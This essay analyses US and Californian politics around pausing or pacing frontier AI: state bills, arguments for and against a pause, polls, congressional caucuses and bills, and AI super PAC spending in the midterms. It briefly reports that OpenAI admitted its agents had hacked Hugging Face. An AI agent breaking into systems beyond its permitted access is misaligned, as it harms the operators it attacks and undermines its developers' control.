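Attorney General Rob Bonta, the advocacy group Encode, and the Secure AI Project sponsor SB 27 and AB 1. Mowshowitz reports that several OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees support the bills in a personal capacity. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said at the press conference that companies know basic safety practices but skip them because they "are not willing to risk falling behind". A limit that also applied to their rivals would reduce that fear.

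Mowshowitz endorses SB 27 but says he would not have a year ago, because he would have worried that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks that risk is worth taking because full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away. Someone who expects it to take ten years could agree with the rest of his argument and still oppose the bill.

Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, likes AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its percentage cap on compute. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, warned in November that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he argues that defending "one of the many flawed mechanisms" for pacing is much harder. SB 27 at least gives critics a specific mechanism to attack, and its loopholes lend some support to Leicht's argument.

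The industry will probably repeat objections it has made to other bills. David Sacks, the Trump adviser, complained in October that the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's federal draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This objection is weaker against SB 27, since few start-ups spend $1 billion a year on research. But the cost of frontier research is rising, so legislators would need to revisit that figure. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wants a single national rulebook, but technology companies have already lost fights over this in the US Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast.

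It is also uncertain whether Xavier Becerra, Gavin Newsom's successor as governor, will sign SB 27 and AB 1. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, but his administration later produced a report whose recommendations the two bills partly follow. Adler has publicly urged Becerra to make the bills a priority.

### Can one state set the pace?

California has unusual leverage because so many of the leading AI companies are based there. If the law applied to any developer doing business in the state, a company could escape it only by moving its head office out of the state and giving up its Californian customers and much of its staff. Because a company does its frontier research as a single programme, it could not easily obey the limits in California and ignore them elsewhere, so in practice it would follow them everywhere.

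That reach also makes the bill vulnerable in court. Many of the companies' data centres are in other states, so California would be restricting how they use machines in Texas or Tennessee. The US Supreme Court allowed something similar in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the farm was. But that law applied to meat sold in California, while SB 27 would restrict research that may never lead to a product there. Companies could plausibly argue that the state had exceeded its authority, and a judge could suspend the limits while the case went on.

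California cannot bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal. This would reduce China's gain from an American slowdown but not eliminate it, because Chinese laboratories also do their own research. A delay of a few months is easier to defend on these grounds than one that grows every quarter.

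Congress could also override the bill. The July version of the FRONTIER Act might displace SB 27's monthly reports but not its cap or waiting period, which could leave California with those limits but without its means of checking compliance.

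## What legislators and voters have supported

Many opponents of a pause share its supporters' fears but often disagree with them about what legislators will vote for and whether demanding a halt makes weaker rules easier or harder to pass.

### The case that a pause is bad politics

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced their data-centre moratorium in March 2026. The following week, Leicht argued in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about preventing an AI catastrophe should oppose a pause. He thinks AI development is going better than anyone could reasonably have expected, because chips are scarce enough to limit sudden jumps in capability, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. In his view, a pause would disrupt these conditions, and the industry might restart on worse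 terms.

Leicht's political argument starts with who supports a pause. Sanders is on the left of American politics, but on the right, Senator Josh Hawley expressed sympathy with the concerns behind the bill, and allies of the strategist Steve Bannon have similar worries. Leicht calls this a horseshoe, because the two ends are closer to each other than to the middle. Earlier ideas that united Sanders and Hawley, such as a cap on credit-card interest, made no progress. A similar alliance helped defeat the 2025 attempt to override state AI laws, but its members only had to agree on what they opposed, whereas to pass a pause they would have to agree on the details.

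Leicht also expects moderates to attack the idea. Condemning a moratorium is an easy way for legislators who want some AI rules to show that they aren't hostile to technology. He notes that within hours of the announcement, Democratic moderates such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman called it "idiocy" and "China First".

Leicht's biggest worry is that a pause might pass in a weakened form, which he thinks would be worse than no pause. People who fear for their jobs, their electricity bills or the environment have larger lobbies than people who fear extinction, so those who fear extinction would lose most of the arguments over details. Congress might halt construction without controlling chip exports, or restrict the release of models but not their use inside companies. Congress would also want a victory before the next presidential primaries, and a treaty would take much longer. If only the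 United States stopped, money, researchers and chips would move elsewhere, and a single country that refused to sign a later treaty could become a haven for AI development.

Leicht is persuasive about how legislators behave. The claim that a partial pause is worse than none is less certain because it depends on how quickly the industry could regroup abroad. A pause that delayed American companies by a year and let foreign ones gain three months might still be worthwhile to someone who expects catastrophe soon.

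### Why the radical flank might not help

Campaigners often justify an unpopular demand by citing the radical flank effect, in which an extreme group makes moderates with similar aims look reasonable. The sociologist Herbert Haines described it in the 1980s, after finding that outside donors gave more to moderate civil rights organisations as Black radicalism grew. An extreme group can also make moderates look less reasonable if the public associates the two.

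Leicht thinks it fails for AI because moderates benefit only if they want a milder version of the same thing, and in March he could find none who did. Warner and Fetterman rejected the whole premise, and a recent proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin seemed to him to address different issues.

He also doubts that a diluted version would help. Climate activists gain something from almost any measure that cuts emissions, even a weak one. But a moderate who borrows from the campaign for an AI pause will probably take the popular complaint about jobs and leave out the danger of losing control.

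His alternative has three steps. Governments would first require transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection, and hire people who can understand what the companies send them. They would then build a closely supervised market for independent assessments. They would decide which further interventions are needed only after learning from both. This is a gradual form of control-focused governance, and it depends on having time to learn.

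### The case for asking openly

Connor Leahy, who now runs the American side of the campaign group ControlAI, and Gabe made the opposite case on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. They had heard many people in AI safety reason that stopping would be best but is infeasible, so it is better to ask for something feasible and keep quiet about the rest. Leahy and Gabe call this lying, even if every individual statement is true.

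Leahy and Gabe also think it is self-defeating for experts who privately want a halt to ask publicly for something milder. They tell their colleagues that "YOU ARE the Overton window" (the range of policies that people consider respectable). Politicians judge whether a demand is extreme partly by how many experts make it, so if these experts all ask for less, the few who do ask for a halt look like cranks, and the halt stays infeasible.

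Leahy and Gabe's main example was responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models improve. Supporters presented these as a pragmatic middle ground between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe complained that AI companies then used the policies to argue that development could safely continue. They accused Paul Christiano, who had helped devise the policies, of "the loudest silence".

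Several people who replied disliked the word "lying". One pointed out that somebody who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they want $20. Another, who worked in animal advocacy, thought an uncompromising demand works best when most people already agree with the goal, and doubted that AI safety had that much support yet. A third suggested that many of the people accused of lying didn't believe that development should stop.

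The minimum-wage reply seems right about honesty, but it doesn't answer the strategic argument. Campaigners can back a modest bill and say openly that they want more, as Leahy himself did when ControlAI endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act as a first step.

### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

Since late 2024, ControlAI has spoken plainly about the threat from AI in meetings with members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) describes these meetings. By December 2025, more than 100 of the roughly 1,750 members of these bodies, or about 6 per cent, had signed ControlAI's statement.

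The group reports that few of the politicians had followed the subject closely. The statement begins with public warnings from leading scientists and company heads, which the group found especially useful because a politician takes less risk repeating a Nobel laureate's warning than relying on a campaign group.

The demand was milder than ControlAI's own aim. The statement says that superintelligent AI would endanger national and global security, and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but it does not call for a ban. Labour had made that promise before winning the 2024 election, so its members could sign without opposing party policy.

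When the hundredth politician signed, no law had followed and the government had not introduced a bill. The campaign is good evidence that talk of extinction does not make politicians stop listening. But signing a statement commits a politician to very little, and the campaign has not shown that the signatories would vote for a halt.

### Congress since March

Leicht's prediction that a pause would not pass has held so far. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, urging them to stop developing advanced AI and warning that Congress might step in (TechRepublic, *Bernie Sanders Urges OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to Pause Advanced AI Development*, 2026). He introduced the superintelligence ban in September. On December 2, he told the Senate that AI was a national emergency, though only the president can formally declare one (Gioino, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national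 emergency*, 2026). The ban had not moved since it reached the Senate Commerce Committee.

But bills with centrist support have not passed either. By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was one on electricity costs, which News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called "relatively toothless". The failure of Sanders's bills is therefore weak evidence about pauses in particular.

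Senator Elissa Slotkin, one of Leicht's own examples, is the clearest evidence against him. In March the Michigan Democrat introduced a bill to stop the Defense Department from using AI to kill without human authorisation, spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons (Slotkin, *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use*, 2026). By December 7 she wanted an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centres and selling powerful chips to China. Popli (2026) reports in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* that she had not called for this before.

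Slotkin and Sanders, the Senate's two best-known supporters of a pause, respond differently to the most common objection, that a pause would put China ahead. Slotkin presents the pause as a matter of national security. The chip ban helps her answer the objection, though it would not stop Chinese companies from using the chips they already have. Sanders puts more weight on working with China.

Much of Slotkin's plan is also about oversight. The headline of its launch announcement, republished by Targeted News Service, mentions oversight, an "AI Bill of Rights" and corporate accountability, but not the pause. As a first step, Slotkin (2026) proposes a joint committee of both chambers "with full power to pass laws and conduct oversight of the industry". The model is the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which existed from 1946 to 1977 and, unlike most joint committees, could draft legislation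 and send it to both chambers. It oversaw a growing nuclear industry and arsenal, so it is a better precedent for controlling a technology than for halting one. Legislators could support the committee and ignore the pause. Senator Gallego has proposed a similar body, a bipartisan select committee in the Senate.

### The House caucus

Other moderates have acted more as Leicht predicted. On November 19, Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The caucus will brief members after AI incidents, put congressional offices in touch with experts, and give members outside the relevant committees a say in AI policy, according to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026).

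The AI safety caucus has 26 founding members besides its three chairs. Seven are Republicans, including three from Utah. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, considers the Republican membership notable because the White House firmly opposes regulation. The caucus's members include Greg Casar, who leads the superintelligence ban in the House, and Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who wrote the main control-focused bills.

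The caucus plans to develop its own proposals and endorse existing bills that have support from both parties. That rules out Sanders's bills until a Republican sponsors one. Whitesides contrasts the caucus's "targeted" solutions with a ban on AI, much as Leicht expected moderates to do.

But the caucus's launch statement lists "loss of control over advanced systems" among the main threats and barely mentions the economy. Leicht had feared that the caucus would drop that danger in favour of jobs. In September the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group of House centrists, asked President Trump to seek closer coordination with China on AI testing and incident reports. Leicht could not find friendly moderates like these in March.

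This might be the radical flank effect, or it might equally be a response to the summer's hacking incidents, which the caucus cites in its launch statement. The incidents coincided with the campaign for a pause, so nobody can separate their effects with confidence. The timing suggests the incidents mattered more, since Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

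There is also some support for Leahy and Gabe's prediction that campaigning for a halt would get easier each time a prominent insider spoke plainly. Such statements have given Sanders better material, and he built much of his December speech on them, but they have not yet won him more votes. According to *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026), he planned to cite people including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Paul Christiano, now on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, whose silence Leahy and Gabe had complained about in 2023.

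### What the polls ask

Supporters of nearly every AI policy can cite a favourable poll, largely because pollsters ask different questions. The most popular proposal is also the vaguest. In a Quinnipiac University poll cited by Newsweek, 91 per cent of Americans wanted the country to establish safety guardrails for AI.

Some of the other polls involved organisations with an interest in the results. The AI Policy Institute, which favours stricter rules, commissioned a YouGov poll on slowing AI down. The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI each commissioned one on superintelligence. Gallup worked with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and national security think tank. YouGov also ran its own poll on the 2023 pause letter, as did the research organisation Rethink Priorities.

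| Policy | Pollster and date | Sample | What the pollster asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Quinnipiac, cited December 2026 | Americans | Should the US establish safety guardrails for AI? | 91% yes |
| Safety rules at the cost of speed | Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep safety and data rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible? | 80% rules, 9% speed |
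| Slowing down | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | 1,001 US voters | Slow AI development down or speed it up? | 72% slow, 8% speed up |
| Six-month pause | YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development? | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Pause | Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | About 2,400 US adults | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
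| No superintelligence yet | Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until proven safe, or never |
| Ban on superintelligence | YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Should the law forbid AI that is smarter than humans? | 60% yes |

Support seems to fall as the policy gets more drastic, from about nine in ten for guardrails to between 51 and 69 per cent for a pause or ban. Every figure in the table is still a majority. The comparison is rough because the polls span more than three years and two countries.

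The two pause polls took place in the same month but differ by 18 percentage points, which shows how much wording can matter. YouGov first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had asked for a pause because of "profound risks to society and humanity", which probably increased support. Both polls are from the month after GPT-4 appeared, so they are poor evidence of what Americans would think of a pause now.

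The Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent figure includes both people who would never allow superhuman AI and people who would allow it once it was proved safe. The second group might be content with strict licensing, so citing the figure as support for a permanent ban overstates it. The 91 per cent figure doesn't establish support for a particular bill either, because "guardrails" could mean Sanders's new federal department or a voluntary code of practice.

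Newer polls suggest that the public is still worried. An October 2026 AP-NORC report is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans said there was at least a "moderate" risk of advanced AI destroying humanity (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. This distrust is an argument for binding rules over voluntary promises, but it does not show that people want the companies to stop.

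### What polls cannot show

Only Gallup's question includes a tradeoff, slower progress, which is a small sacrifice for people who already think AI is moving too fast. People answering the other questions can support a pause without considering that it might lead to job losses or delay a medical treatment.

The polls also don't measure how many people would change their vote over the issue. Suppose 64 per cent of voters favour a ban on superintelligence and 20 per cent oppose it. If one supporter in 100 would switch to a candidate who backs the ban, the candidate gains 0.64 per cent of the electorate. If one opponent in 20 would leave, the candidate loses 1 per cent. On these invented but plausible figures, a candidate loses votes by backing a policy that voters favour by three to one. Politicians know this, which is one reason popular proposals can stall in committee for years.

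Data centres are the exception, because polls and votes on them agree. Giella reports that 70 per cent of Americans told Gallup they opposed building AI data centres in their area, and nearly half were strongly opposed. In November, voters passed 46 of the 47 ballot measures that would restrict them.

### President Trump's position

Any federal bill also needs President Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto. Trump's statements on AI have changed several times since the summer:

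- On September 14 he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.
- On October 4 he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the national intelligence director, Jay Clayton.
- In early November, Reuters reported him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.
- On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management. In the same speech he said "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

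Trump now talks more about the risks but has not accepted binding rules. His administration's system for reviewing frontier models before release, under Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. In August, five Democratic senators demanded to know how the system worked. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) described the administration's responses to new models as haphazard.

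Yet the same administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. It seems to dislike permanent rules more than intervention, so a bill that gave officials discretion, such as the Kill Switch Act, might have a better chance of Trump's signature than one with detailed duties. A mandatory pause has very little chance, unless Trump could present it as a deal he had made with Beijing.

### AI in the midterms

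Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and Sanders told CNN that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". The data-centre measures are only partial evidence for his claim, because a voter who opposes a data centre in their town may not object to building it elsewhere.

One new senator, Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI. In October he published a plan that opened with the summer's AI security breaches, including the attack on Hugging Face (Avachat, 2026, *AI Under Control*). Curi reports that El-Sayed has backed proposals similar to Sanders's pause and ban. So from January both of Michigan's senators will have spoken in favour of stopping some AI development. In October, Representative Summer Lee of Pennsylvania also joined the calls for a pause on new data centres (Deto, 2026, *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers*).

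It is hard to show that AI decided any of these races. The party that holds the White House usually loses seats in midterm elections, and a vote for a Democrat could have been about prices, the war with Iran or Trump.

### The money on both sides

Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Two networks of them took opposing sides on AI regulation. Leading the Future, funded largely by an OpenAI executive and investors in the company, opposed candidates who wanted strict state regulation. Public First supported candidates who favoured AI safeguards, and Anthropic gave it $20 million.

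Together the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). They spent $21.3 million of this on one candidate, Alex Bores, whom one side supported and the other opposed. Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running for a House seat in Manhattan. He lost in June, but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

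Leading the Future may have hoped the defeat would frighten other candidates, but it had less success in the autumn. By late October, only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million available. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

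Most of the Republicans the AI groups backed then lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counts the cryptocurrency and AI industries together. Their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the morning after the election. The industries had spent $74.7 million on those nine races and $28.3 million on the other three, so about 73 per cent of the money went to races they lost. Much of it was probably crypto money, because Leading the Future had spent little on the general election as of a week earlier. Both industries did much better in safe seats, but White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that those candidates were always going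 to win.

These results weaken the idea that opposing the AI industry ends a political career. They don't show that voters rewarded anyone for supporting regulation, since Republicans lost across the country. Money also buys influence between elections. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," wrote Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, according to Newsweek. He accuses technology executives of writing their own rules and funding the politicians who pass them.

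### Counting the bills

Sponsors and votes are a better guide than speeches to what legislators will support. The table counts the main measures on frontier AI and data centres.

| Type of measure | Number | With sponsors from both parties | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bills to halt model development or data-centre construction | 2 | 0 | Committee |
| Federal bills for testing, audits, incident reports or shutdown | 5 | At least 4 | Introduced; neither chamber has passed one |
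| Federal bills to pace AI | 0 | 0 | Amodei's outline |
| State laws on frontier AI oversight | 3 | Not counted | Enacted in California, New York and Illinois |
| State bills to pace AI | 1 | 0 | Introduced in California in December 2026 |
| Ballot measures restricting data centres | 47 | Not applicable | Voters passed 46 |

Four federal bills have support from both parties: the FRONTIER Act, the Kill Switch Act, Whitesides's bill on automated AI research, and the evaluation programme that Hawley proposed with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. A fifth bill, from Moran, covers incident reporting. The sponsors have mostly kept their demands small. In Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026), Hawley called his bill "pretty modest", although it would keep a model off the market if its developer refused testing.

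Hawley also only partly fits the horseshoe pattern. He sympathised with the worries behind the data-centre moratorium, but the bill he put his name to is about testing. Several members of the House caucus likewise talk about catastrophe but sponsor bills on audits. Control-focused bills are currently the common ground between the two parties' concerns, even for some politicians on the outer wings.

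Hearings should be easier to get from January, when Democrats take over the committees. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, where he could question AI executives about jobs and safety. But his proposed superintelligence ban went to the Commerce Committee, so someone else will decide whether it advances.

A minority of senators can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Democrats will have at least 56 seats, so a safety bill would need up to four Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it. A pause would need up to six if Warner and Fetterman still opposed it and every other Democrat voted in favour.
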